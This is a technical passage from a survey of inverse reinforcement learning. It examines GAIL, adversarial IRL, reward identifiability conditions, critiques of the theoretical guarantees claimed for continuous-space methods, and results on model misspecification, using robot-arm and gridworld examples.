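The discriminator now has only the cost and Z to learn. Its loss is the average of −log D over demonstrations plus the average of −log(1 − D) over samples. Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

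Z = average of exp(−c(τ)) / [½exp(−c(τ))/Z + ½q(τ)],

taken over an equal mixture of demonstrations and samples. This is the importance-sampling estimate of Z with the demonstrations mixed in. At that value of Z, the gradient with respect to the cost's parameters equals the maximum-entropy gradient. The generator minimises the average of log(1 − D) − log D, which simplifies to E_q[c] − H(q) + log Z, the sampler's objective in guided cost learning.

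Mixing in the demonstrations steadies the estimate because it keeps the fraction inside the average in the formula for Z from exceeding 2Z, so no trajectory has more than twice the average weight. However, the formula uses the model's density in place of the unknown density of the demonstrations, so the estimate of Z is reliable only when the model already fits them well.

Since the policy's density is available, an engineer could skip the discriminator and maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, which is behavioural cloning. The two approaches fail differently when the policy is too simple. Suppose the operator passes a box sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, but the policy can represent only one band of trajectories. Maximum likelihood stretches the band across the box, as a quadratic cost does. Adversarial training tends to fit the trajectories on one side, because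 it penalises trajectories unlike any demonstration.

### Imitation without a reward

If imitation is the only aim, learning a reward may be unnecessary. Ho and Ermon (2016) made this argument in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* using the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. Multiplying each pair's frequency by its cost and summing over all pairs gives the policy's expected cost.

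In maximum-entropy IRL, the reward weights are the multipliers that enforce matching feature counts. If the cost can be any function at all, every state-action pair acts as its own feature, and the multipliers enforce a match of the whole occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon proved that running IRL with a convex penalty ψ on the cost, and then solving the forward problem, gives the policy that minimises

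ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) − H(π),

where ρ and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert, and ψ* is a function determined by ψ. The choice of penalty on the cost is therefore also a choice of how to measure distance from the expert. With no penalty, the policy must match the expert exactly. That is useless with a few recordings, because the policy could never visit any pair that the recordings lack.

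Their own penalty makes ψ* a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of relative entropy, which a discriminator can estimate from state-action pairs. The algorithm, known as GAIL, alternates between training the discriminator and updating the policy to make it harder to distinguish from the expert. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions and exact optimisation, while the experiments used neural networks in continuous spaces.

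Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder tasks it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On a simulated humanoid it equalled the expert, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching with a simple arm. GAIL needed about as many practice runs as it had taken to train the expert on the true reward, which is a serious drawback on a physical robot.

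Scores on tasks that end when the robot falls call for some caution. GAIL's reward is positive at every step, so staying upright longer brings more reward regardless of what the discriminator has learned. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a constant positive reward is enough to produce competent-looking behaviour in Hopper, a one-legged robot used in GAIL's tests. They recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length.

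GAIL doesn't leave a usable reward after training. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, so a reward computed from it is the same for every action. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that Ho and Ermon did not set out to study the learned reward.

### Separating the reward from the dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to recover the reward that GAIL discards. They first implemented the GAN version of guided cost learning and found that discriminating between whole trajectories worked poorly. Their algorithm, adversarial IRL (AIRL), judges single steps instead:

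D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / [exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)].

When the policy equals the expert's and D is ½ everywhere, exp f equals the expert's action probability. In the soft Bellman equations, the logarithm of that probability is the action's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s).

The advantage is a valid reward for the original task, but it ties the reward to the original dynamics, so an arm that maximises it would keep swinging round a box that is no longer there. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a shaping term built from another function, h:

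f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

They proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the soft value function plus a constant, under the following conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The dynamics are "decomposable", a condition on how states connect.
- Training reaches the global optimum.

The proof is short. At the optimum f is the advantage, which for deterministic dynamics is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting the two expressions for f equal and rearranging gives

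g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)].

The left side doesn't depend on s′, so V − h must have the same value at every state that can follow s. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs joins them. Dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. In that case V − h is constant everywhere, and by the equation g − r is constant too.

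### Where the theorem stops

Gleave and Toyer show that an ordinary gridworld can fail the condition. If the cells are coloured like a checkerboard and every action moves to a neighbouring cell, each cell's successors all have the opposite colour, so no chain links the two colours. Suppose γ = 0.99, and the reward is raised by 0.99 on every black cell and lowered by 1 on every white cell. Because the agent alternates between colours, the discounted total of these changes is the same for every route from a given starting cell. An expert's behaviour therefore can't reveal whether they are part of the reward. If the agent later gains the ability to stand still, it can collect an extra 99 in discounted reward by staying on a black cell forever.

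A similar problem can arise in continuous control. Suppose a command a accelerates the hand on the rail. The state is a position x and a velocity v, and one step gives x′ = x + v and v′ = v + a. All successors of a state have the same position, so states at different positions are never linked. For any function Φ of position, the shaping term γΦ(x + v) − Φ(x) depends only on the current state, so AIRL could include it in g. Any deterministic linear system with fewer commands than state variables has the same problem. The extra term does not change the best policy if a motor weakens, because x′ is still x + v, but it can if a new wall stops the hand short of x + v.

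Fu and colleagues say that their test environments satisfy the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for most of these benchmarks, satisfy it.

Fu and colleagues also stated a theorem on state-only rewards that requires decomposable dynamics but not deterministic ones. This theorem is false for some random dynamics. If every action leads to every state with equal probability, all states are linked, as decomposability requires, but the expert's choices give no information about a state-only reward.

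A result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, leads to a more exact condition for finite problems. They proved that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the expert's policy with v as its soft value:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s,a].

If the reward depends only on the state, the right side must be the same for every action. Two choices of v can both satisfy this only if the expected next value of their difference is the same for every action. So the expert's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action. On the checkerboard, colour is another such function, so the policy doesn't determine the reward up to a constant.

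The requirement that training reach the global optimum is also hard to meet. Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL is not guaranteed to reach it in general. They also note that the objective of AIRL's discriminator matches maximum-entropy IRL only without discounting, although researchers routinely use AIRL with discounting.

### Tests of imitation and transfer

To test imitation, Fu and colleagues gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations and averaged the true reward over five runs. The full version of AIRL in this table lets the reward depend on actions.

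| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN version of guided cost learning | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, full | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

AIRL imitates about as well as GAIL. Making its reward depend only on the state halves the score on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, but makes little difference on Swimmer. A state-only reward cannot, for example, penalize effort, as the rewards in many control tasks do.

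The transfer tests are more informative about the reward. In random problems with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new dynamics. The version with action-dependent rewards did only slightly better than random. In a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, state-only AIRL was the only method that consistently found the goal. The policies from the other methods headed along the old route, which the wall now blocked.

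The hardest test disabled and shrank two legs of the Ant, a four-legged robot. With a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. The GAN version of guided cost learning scored about −44, and the policy GAIL had learned before the legs were changed scored −58.8. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, more than twice AIRL's score.

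These continuous tests provide little evidence about whether a neural network can represent a transferable reward, because Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a neural network only for the shaping term h. They also found that rewards often fit the current policy and lose the signals they gave to earlier policies, which makes the rewards hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce this problem, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. Guided cost learning had a similar weakness in the pouring task.

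*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lets the reward depend on actions and replaces the free shaping function with one based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future states.

### The dispute over poor transfer

Several later groups found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute part of this to soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old samples and rewards policy entropy. They prove that training AIRL with it adds a term to the reward that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the original dynamics. Their proof assumes that the learner's objective includes entropy but the expert's does not. If both objectives give entropy the same weight, as in Fu and colleagues' theory,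 the extra term cancels.

They also propose replacing decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states, averaged over the expert's actions, and I is the identity matrix. The checkerboard is a counterexample, because it meets this condition whenever some cell can be reached from every other cell under the expert's policy, but its reward remains ambiguous. Differences in next states between actions identify a state-only reward, and averaging over actions discards them.

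*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) relies on the same rank condition. It shows that a random transition matrix meets the condition with high probability when there are many states, and concludes that poor transfer comes from the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than from AIRL itself. The counterexample undermines that conclusion. The random matrices are also a poor model of a robot arm, because they let any state lead to any other, but an arm can move only to nearby states.

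Both papers recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation, which uses only fresh samples from the current policy, and then training the new policy with soft actor-critic. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou report that this combination significantly improves transfer. The improvement could be real even though the rank condition doesn't explain it, because a less erratic policy gives the discriminator more consistent samples.

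## The claim that these methods rest on heuristic support

In 2021, Dexter and colleagues criticized seven methods for continuous states that had appeared between 2011 and 2020. The seven were path-integral IRL, relative-entropy IRL, Levine and Koltun's local method, guided cost learning, and three methods that use policy gradients. Dexter and colleagues wrote that these methods "do not provide any theoretical guarantees or the insight that comes with them". The only comparable proofs they knew of were for finite state spaces.

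In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) repeated the complaint and extended it to continuous actions. They wrote that leading IRL algorithms "are empirically successful but lack formal guarantees", and argued that guarantees matter most where a failure could kill someone. Their introduction follows the 2021 one closely, but their list of unproven methods shares only guided cost learning and Levine and Koltun's method with the 2021 list. It adds adversarial IRL, Dvijotham and Todorov's method, and three more recent imitation algorithms.

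Dexter and colleagues state guarantees for their own algorithm's correctness, sample requirements and computing time, but they don't specify which guarantees they find missing in other methods. A proof about an IRL method could establish at least five different properties, and a method can have some of them without the others.

### Five things a guarantee could establish

A reward is identifiable if unlimited demonstrations would determine it, up to stated changes such as adding a constant. This depends on the model of the expert, not on the algorithm used to fit that model. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) avoid having to pick one reward by estimating the whole set that fits the expert's behaviour. Their result covers finite-horizon problems with a simulator. They describe it as a step towards closing IRL's "theory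 gap", so Dexter and colleagues' complaint was still current two years later.

An estimate is consistent if it approaches the right value as demonstrations and samples accumulate. Identifiability doesn't guarantee consistency. For the expert with a fourth-power penalty on errors, the exact likelihood determines the weight, but the estimate from the Laplace approximation converges to three times that weight as demonstrations accumulate.

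A bound on the approximation error limits how far an estimate of Z, or of the gradient, can be from the exact value for a given number of samples. Consistency alone doesn't provide such a bound. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the importance-sampling estimate of Z is unbiased as long as every trajectory has some chance of being drawn. But the fitting uses log Z, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average. If three trajectories have costs of 0, 1 and 2, log Z is 0.41, but the logarithm of an estimate from one uniformly drawn sample averages 0.10. More samples reduce this bias, and an error bound would give the rate.

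Convergence means that the optimiser reaches the best value of its objective. For nonlinear rewards, researchers often prove a weaker result. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) gives an algorithm that gets within ε of a stationary point after a number of policy and reward updates proportional to 1/ε². The slope of the objective is zero at a stationary point, but the point can be a poor local maximum.

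A bound on policy loss limits how badly the learned policy can perform after a finite number of demonstrations. A weaker guarantee limits how far the expert is from optimal under the learned reward. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) uses this distance to measure how compatible a reward is with the expert. A small distance proves little on its own, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal and the distance zero. A bound on policy loss has to compare the learned policy with the expert's, either directly or under the expert's own reward.

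Renard and colleagues prove both kinds of result for their entropy-regularised algorithm. The 1/ε² sample count applies to the weaker guarantee. To find a reward whose optimal policy is within ε of the expert's, the algorithm needs an expected number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies the expected number of samples by 16 instead of four.

### Inferring a reward from policy gradients

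The three policy-gradient methods on the 2021 list don't use Z. If the expert's policy has adjustable parameters and is optimal for the expert's reward, no small change to the parameters can raise the return, so the slope of the return with respect to each parameter is zero. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, look for the reward that brings these slopes closest to zero. They estimate the slopes from the demonstrations, without solving the forward problem or running any other policy.

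For example, suppose an operator's hand is one unit from a cup and covers a fraction k of that distance in a single step. The squared distance left is (1 − k)² and the squared effort is k². If the operator chooses k = 0.6, the slopes of the two terms with respect to k are −0.8 and 1.2. The only weights that add to 1 and make the weighted slopes cancel are 0.6 on distance and 0.4 on effort.

With a linear reward, finding the weights requires only linear algebra. Pirotta and Restelli did this in less than two seconds on a five-dimensional linear-quadratic problem with 1,000 recorded episodes. An iterative search for the same weights took between four minutes and an hour, depending on how they estimated the gradient.

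They also prove an error bound. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the given features, with non-negative weights that add to 1, and that the estimated gradient for each feature is within ε of the true one. The distance between the estimated and true weights is then at most

√(2 − 2√(1 − (ε/ρ)²)),

provided that ε is less than ρ. Here ρ is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the shape whose corners are the estimated gradients. With two features and one policy parameter, the shape is a line segment and ρ is half its length. If the estimates in the reaching example are −0.7 and 1.3, then ε is 0.1, ρ is 1, and the estimated weights are 0.65 and 0.35. They are off by 0.07, and the bound allows 0.10.

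A bound on the error in the estimated weights also limits the policy loss. The policy that is best for the estimated weights scores at least as well as the expert under those weights. Under the true weights, it can therefore fall short of the expert by at most the error in the weights multiplied by the distance between its feature counts and the expert's.

The 2021 criticism is therefore wrong about this paper, whose theorem applies to continuous states and actions. The theorem takes the gradient errors as given, however, and Pirotta and Restelli refer to earlier research for bounds on them when the policy is Gaussian. If the expert's policy is unknown, the engineer must first fit one to the demonstrations, and ε must also cover the error from that fit. Pirotta and Restelli warn that if the expert is not optimal for any weighted sum of the features, the learned reward can lead to a policy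 arbitrarily different from the expert's unless the remaining gradient is small.

Another of their results, that the search is a convex problem whenever the reward is a convex function of its parameters, holds for linear rewards but not in general. Suppose the expert chooses between an action worth ω² and an action worth 1, and the policy parameter is the probability of choosing the first. Both rewards are convex in ω. The slope of the expected reward with respect to that probability is ω² − 1, and its square is not convex because it has separate minima at ω = −1 and ω = 1 with a peak between them.

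A zero slope also does not guarantee that the expert is optimal. Reversing the signs of both weights in the reaching example still gives a slope of zero, but makes the operator's movement the worst available. Pirotta and Restelli avoid this case by requiring non-negative weights. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use the curvature, preferring rewards under which small departures from the expert's policy reduce the expected return the most. Their method also builds its own reward features from the demonstrations.

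They prove that in a finite problem, even the most flexible policy leaves at least one undetermined number per state. A 50 × 50 grid with four moves has 10,000 state-action pairs and at least 2,500 undetermined numbers. For continuous problems, they interpolate between the state-action pairs the expert visited. Choosing a reward by its exact curvature takes too much computation for almost all real problems, so they use a shortcut they call the "trace heuristic". It discards features whose curvature has mixed signs, reverses the sign of some others, and weights the rest by their total curvature. The 2021 description fits this step well.

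Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, treat finding a reward as a constrained maximum-likelihood problem. They use the likelihood to group experts who appear to share a reward, and they test the method on simulated tasks and data from a real social network. A likelihood gives a better reason for choosing an estimate than a rule of thumb does, but it doesn't by itself bound the estimate's error.

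### Testing the argument premise by premise

The criticism is easier to check as an argument with two premises:

1. Each method replaces an exact quantity with an approximation.
2. The approximation has no error bound for the tasks on which researchers tested it.

If both are true, the evidence that the method works on those tasks is experimental. The table sets the premises against each method.

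| Method | Exact quantity | Replacement | Error of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-entropy IRL | Expected feature counts | Weighted sample of trajectories | Shrinks with more samples; the number needed depends on a relative entropy that the experiments did not report |
| Path-integral IRL | Z | Unweighted sum over sampled paths | Persists unless the paths are evenly spread |
| Local method | Z | Gaussian around each demonstration | Zero for linear dynamics and quadratic reward; no bound for the tasks tested |
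| GPIRL | Average over possible reward functions | Posterior mean | Zero if every state is an inducing point; otherwise no bound |
| Guided cost learning | Z | Weighted samples from a learned policy, plus the demonstrations | No bound; the weights use an estimated density for the demonstrations |
| Adversarial IRL | Best possible discriminator | Neural network trained on samples | No bound |
| Gradient IRL (Pirotta and Restelli) | Gradient of the expert's return | Estimate from demonstrations | Bounds exist for Gaussian policies |

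The first premise holds for every method in the table, but not for maximum-entropy IRL with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, where the partition function Z has a closed form. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's helicopter controller is an example of that case, and it is on neither list of criticised methods.

The second premise covers very different situations. For relative-entropy IRL, Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule gives the rough number of samples needed, but Boularias and colleagues did not report the quantity the rule requires. An engineer could estimate it, but a sampler that misses the important trajectories would make that estimate unreliable too. For the local method, mathematicians have bounded the error of the Laplace approximation in other problems, but not in IRL. For path-integral IRL with unweighted samples, the algebra shows that the error remains as the sample grows, which is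 a worse problem than a missing proof.

The next table covers the other four guarantees. "Not proved" means that the method's designers gave no proof.

| Method | Identifiable reward | Consistent estimate | Optimiser converges | Bounded policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-entropy IRL | Not proved; depends on the baseline | Yes for the fitted model, if the sampler covers every trajectory | Yes for a fixed batch, if a finite maximum exists | Stated, but fails under random dynamics |
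| Path-integral IRL | Proved for a related model with a fixed control cost | False for unevenly spread, unweighted paths | For a fixed set of paths, not for the whole loop | Not proved |
| Local method, linear reward | Not proved | False in general | Yes, where the score is defined | Not proved |
| Gaussian-process rewards | Not proved | Not proved; the continuous version inherits the Laplace error | Not proved; GPIRL uses restarts | Not proved |
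| Guided cost learning | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| Adversarial IRL | For state-only rewards, under strict conditions | Not proved | Assumed | Not proved |
| Gradient IRL, linear reward | Yes, if ρ is above zero | Yes, as the gradient errors shrink | Yes | Follows from the bound on the weights |

Relative-entropy IRL converges because its dual is concave. The sampled version of the dual is also concave, so gradient ascent on a fixed batch can't get stuck at a poor local maximum. Boularias and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to set thresholds for a limited number of demonstrations, and these are valid once the formula is corrected. But they have no result that combines these parts to relate the number of demonstrations and samples to the quality of the final policy.

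The claim that earlier methods have no theoretical guarantees is therefore false. It is wrong about gradient IRL and relative-entropy IRL, and the 2024 version is also wrong about adversarial IRL and Dvijotham and Todorov's method, which both have identifiability results. It is fair, however, to criticize most of these methods for having no guarantee for the complete algorithm on the continuous tasks used to promote them. This criticism fits guided cost learning best, since neither table lists a proof for it.

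Snoswell and colleagues proved the maximum-entropy formula for random dynamics 12 years after it was published with a heuristic argument. The proof gave the formula stronger theoretical support but did not change its predictions.

### What the experiments can show

If most of the support is experimental, its strength depends largely on the quality of the experiments. Many of them use simulated experts that suit the method being tested, as the synthetic tests of GPIRL and guided cost learning did. Such a test shows whether an algorithm can recover the reward when its assumptions hold. Failure would be serious, but success doesn't show that people behave as the model assumes. A human operator may have habits that simulated experts lack, such as always slowing down halfway.

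The number of repetitions varies widely. Boularias and colleagues averaged their racetrack and gridworld results over 1,000 trials, but they averaged ball-in-a-cup, their only continuous task, over three runs. A learning procedure that worked 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time. Each imitation score for adversarial IRL comes from five runs. By the same 5% standard, five successes in five runs would rule out success rates below about 55%, and eight successes in eight runs would rule out rates below about 69%.

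Boularias and colleagues tested a simple classifier on the racetrack and the gridworld, which copies the expert's most common action in the nearest recorded states. On the racetrack it reached an optimal policy after 100 demonstrations, ten times as many as the IRL methods received. They didn't report a result for it on ball-in-a-cup, the continuous task, so we can't tell from that experiment whether learning a reward worked better than copying.

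When people give the demonstrations, nobody knows the true reward, so researchers have instead counted caught balls and poured almonds, or compared driving speeds. These are reasonable measures of imitation, and a robot's owner may care about little else. But they are weak evidence about the reward, because many rewards can produce the same behavior. The ball-in-a-cup test is especially weak because its measure of success was also one of the reward's features.

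Test conditions have also often been close to the training conditions, as in the ball-in-a-cup and dish-rack tests. Results usually got worse when researchers changed the conditions more, as with guided cost learning when the cup moved and adversarial IRL when the Ant lost the use of two legs. GPIRL is an exception, but it was tested on problems with finite sets of states and actions.

Later experiments have been a useful check on earlier ones. Relative-entropy IRL succeeded at ball-in-a-cup but later failed at placing a plate. The 2011 path-integral algorithm did well on most of Mehrdad and colleagues' tasks but badly on two. Retests are easier when researchers publish their code, as Levine and colleagues did for GPIRL. Mehrdad and colleagues had to write their own versions of the methods they compared, so some of the differences they found may come from their implementations.

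### Working robots and loose bounds

A roboticist could reply that a robot pouring almonds into a cup is better evidence than a theorem about a simpler problem. This is a strong reply, because a physical test checks every part of the system together, including the sensors, the motors and the assumptions about the operator. A theorem leaves its assumptions untested. Dexter and colleagues, for example, assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, which is never true when a person guides a robot's arm.

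For imitation, testing can provide a statistical guarantee. Suppose an engineer fixes the policy after training and runs it in 100 independent trials under the conditions in which it will be used. If all 100 succeed, the engineer can be 95% confident that the success rate is above 97%, because a policy with a 97% success rate would pass every trial less than 5% of the time. This reasoning requires no theory of IRL or bound on Z, so it applies equally well to a neural network, even if nobody can analyse its training.

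The guarantee covers only the policy and conditions tested, not a new cup position or a different policy trained on the same reward. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Kamoutsi and colleagues want proofs for these situations, where a proof would add the most.

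A proof would have to be usable, though. The corrected Hoeffding thresholds for relative-entropy IRL are so loose that they barely constrain a fit to ten demonstrations. Kamoutsi and colleagues tested their own bounds on a problem with one state variable and one action variable, and report a "significant gap" between the number of samples the theory requires and the number that was enough in practice. An engineer who followed such a bound would collect far more data than necessary, and would have to rely on experiments to justify collecting less.

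Even a loose bound can show what the error depends on. Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule explains why relative-entropy IRL needs a sampler close to the expert, and why longer tasks make this harder. Theoretical analysis has also revealed faults in methods that performed well. The published algorithms for the 2008 maximum-entropy model had predicted behaviour well for years before Snoswell and colleagues showed that the algorithms computed only an approximate gradient. In gradient IRL, a small ρ indicates that the demonstrations can't separate two features, and engineers can calculate ρ from the recordings before running the robot.

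## What has been proved about maximum-entropy inference

Maximum-causal-entropy IRL assumes an expert who maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the chosen actions. Even if an analyst could fit this model perfectly, with no error in Z and unlimited demonstrations, the reward could still be ambiguous, and it could be wrong if the expert behaves differently from the model. Researchers have worked out much of both problems for finite sets of states and actions. They have also proved that some fitting algorithms converge, but under assumptions that rarely hold for a robot arm.

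### Reading the reward off the policy

The soft Bellman equations give

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s,a].

An observer who watches an agent for long enough can learn its policy π and perhaps the dynamics, but not the value function V, because V depends on the unknown reward. Cao and colleagues proved that any function v can replace V without changing the policy.

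To see why, let g be the actual soft value under the reward built from v, minus v itself. Substituting the reward into the soft Bellman equations gives

exp g(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′) | s,a]).

The right side is an average, so it cannot exceed exp(γ max g). Hence max g ≤ γ max g, and since γ < 1, g is never positive. The same argument applied to the minimum shows that g is never negative, so it is zero everywhere.

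Rewards built from two different choices of v differ only by potential shaping, averaged over the next state, which leaves one free number per state. Observing an optimal expert leaves the reward much less determined, because such an expert shows only which action is best. An expert who follows this model also shows how much the actions differ in value. If one action is twice as probable as another, its Q is higher by log 2 ≈ 0.69. This assumes that the analyst knows the weight on entropy, which is 1 here.

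The theorem covers every reward function on finite sets, whether it is written as a table, a weighted sum or a neural network. Cao and colleagues expect it to extend to continuous spaces with some technical care. They work out one continuous case in full, with a single state variable, linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward.

The hand on the rail is such a case. With s′ = s + a + noise, a reward of −(s² + a²) and a discount factor of 0.9, the expert closes 59% of the distance to the cup at each step on average. Setting v to zero gives a different reward with exactly the same behaviour:

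r(s,a) = −2.43(a + 0.59s)² + constant.

This reward gives credit for closing 59% of the distance but none for being near the cup. It equals log π, the reward that would explain the expert's behaviour if the expert never looked ahead. Cao and colleagues show that a version of guided cost learning with time-dependent rewards can learn such a reward, which only restates the expert's policy.

Allowing only s² and a² as features rules out the habit reward, which contains the product of s and a, and makes the two weights unique. But the analyst can't use the demonstrations to test this restriction, because for any average response between 0% and 100% and any amount of scatter, some pair of weights fits.

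### Watching the expert under other conditions

Observing a second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can distinguish the two rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5, the second expert would close only 41% of the distance per step under −(s² + a²), but still 59% under the habit reward.

Cao and colleagues proved that two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant if their discount factors or dynamics differ in a suitable way. When only the discount factors γ and γ̃ differ, the calculation is simple. Let V and Ṽ be the two soft values, and define U = γV − γ̃Ṽ and D = V − Ṽ. Both policies must give the same reward, so

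log π(a|s) − log π̃(a|s) = E[U(s′) | s,a] − D(s).

Comparing two actions in the same state removes D and shows how the expected next value of U differs between them. If these differences determine U up to a constant, D follows, and then

V = (U − γ̃D)/(γ − γ̃).

The first step fails when some non-constant function of the state has the same expected next value whatever the expert does, which is also the condition that leaves a state-only reward ambiguous. Colour is such a function on the checkerboard, so a second discount factor doesn't help there. On the rail, any two different discount factors are enough for a quadratic reward, provided that commands move the hand.

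The last formula divides any error in U or D by the difference between the discount factors. Discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25 therefore multiply the error by about 1.4, while 0.95 and 0.94 multiply it by 100. Cao and colleagues used the first pair in a random problem with ten states and five actions. Their fit to one policy reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but got the reward wrong. Fitting both policies recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

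*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the reward from two experts and from three. An engineer can more easily change the dynamics, perhaps by adding a weight to a robot arm, than find two people with known and different discount factors.

### Tasks with a known end

Shaping is also easier to detect when a task stops after a known number of steps, because an expert who can influence the final state will respond to that state's potential. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) worked out when the expert's behaviour in such tasks determines the reward up to a constant. They assume finite sets of states and actions, deterministic dynamics and a reward function that doesn't change during the task.

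With deterministic dynamics, the probabilities of two trajectories from the same start determine the difference between their total rewards. Recovering the reward of each step then requires solving a set of linear equations from enough different trajectories.

Suppose a mouse receives a reward of c for each step at some cheese and d for each step at a door. If it can stay where it is, the paths cheese–cheese–cheese and cheese–cheese–door have total rewards of 3c and 2c + d, so we can work out d − c from their relative probability. If the mouse has to alternate between the two places, only one path starts at the cheese. That path has probability 1 whatever the rewards are, so we can't work out d − c from it.

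For problems in which every state-action pair can lead to every other, Kim and colleagues proved that a long enough horizon determines the reward if and only if the lengths of all cycles have no common divisor greater than 1. One place where the agent can stand still is enough, because standing still is a cycle of length 1. The checkerboard fails again because all its cycles have even lengths. Their test for this condition takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, and it could help experimenters design a maze before they run mice through it.

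Cao and colleagues extended the result to random dynamics in which the actions are varied enough, and to tasks with a known final reward. Both extensions assume that the expert plans for the same final step as the analyst, which may fit a timed game better than a person reaching for a cup.

### An expert who does not fit the model

All these results assume an expert who follows the model exactly, but a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) count a departure from the model as harmless if the fitted reward still ranks all policies in the same order as the expert's reward. By this definition, the only harmless error for the maximum-causal-entropy model is a wrong weight on entropy.

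The proof starts from the changes to a reward that preserve the ranking of all policies: shaping, positive rescaling, and moving reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. If a departure is harmless, the expert must behave as the model would under a reward altered in one of these ways. Shaping and moving reward between next states don't change the model's policy. Rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing the weight on entropy, so a different weight on entropy is the only harmless departure.

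Preserving the whole ranking of policies is a strict standard, because a reward fails it by misordering a single pair of nearly equal policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the size of the error. They remove the effects of shaping and of moving reward between next states, rescale each reward to length 1, and halve the distance between the results. This measure is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in reverse. A value of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rescaled rewards.

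They proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no guarantee can bound the distance between the inferred and true rewards below 0.5. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.98 and the analyst assumes 0.99. The expert's reward could contain the term 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which has no effect on the expert's behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.99, this term is the sum of 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which has no effect on behaviour, and −0.01Φ(s′), which is a preference about the next state. If Φ is large enough, this preference dominates the reward, and replacing Φ with −Φ reverses the ranking of policies. The expert's policy is the same for Φ and −Φ, so the analyst infers the same reward in both cases, and that reward must be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from one of the two possible true rewards.

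The result for wrong dynamics is similar. If an action is equally likely to take the arm to a place with a reward of 1,000 or one with a reward of −1,000, the expected reward is zero. An analyst who believes the odds are 51 to 49 in favor of the first place will calculate an expected reward of 20 per attempt.

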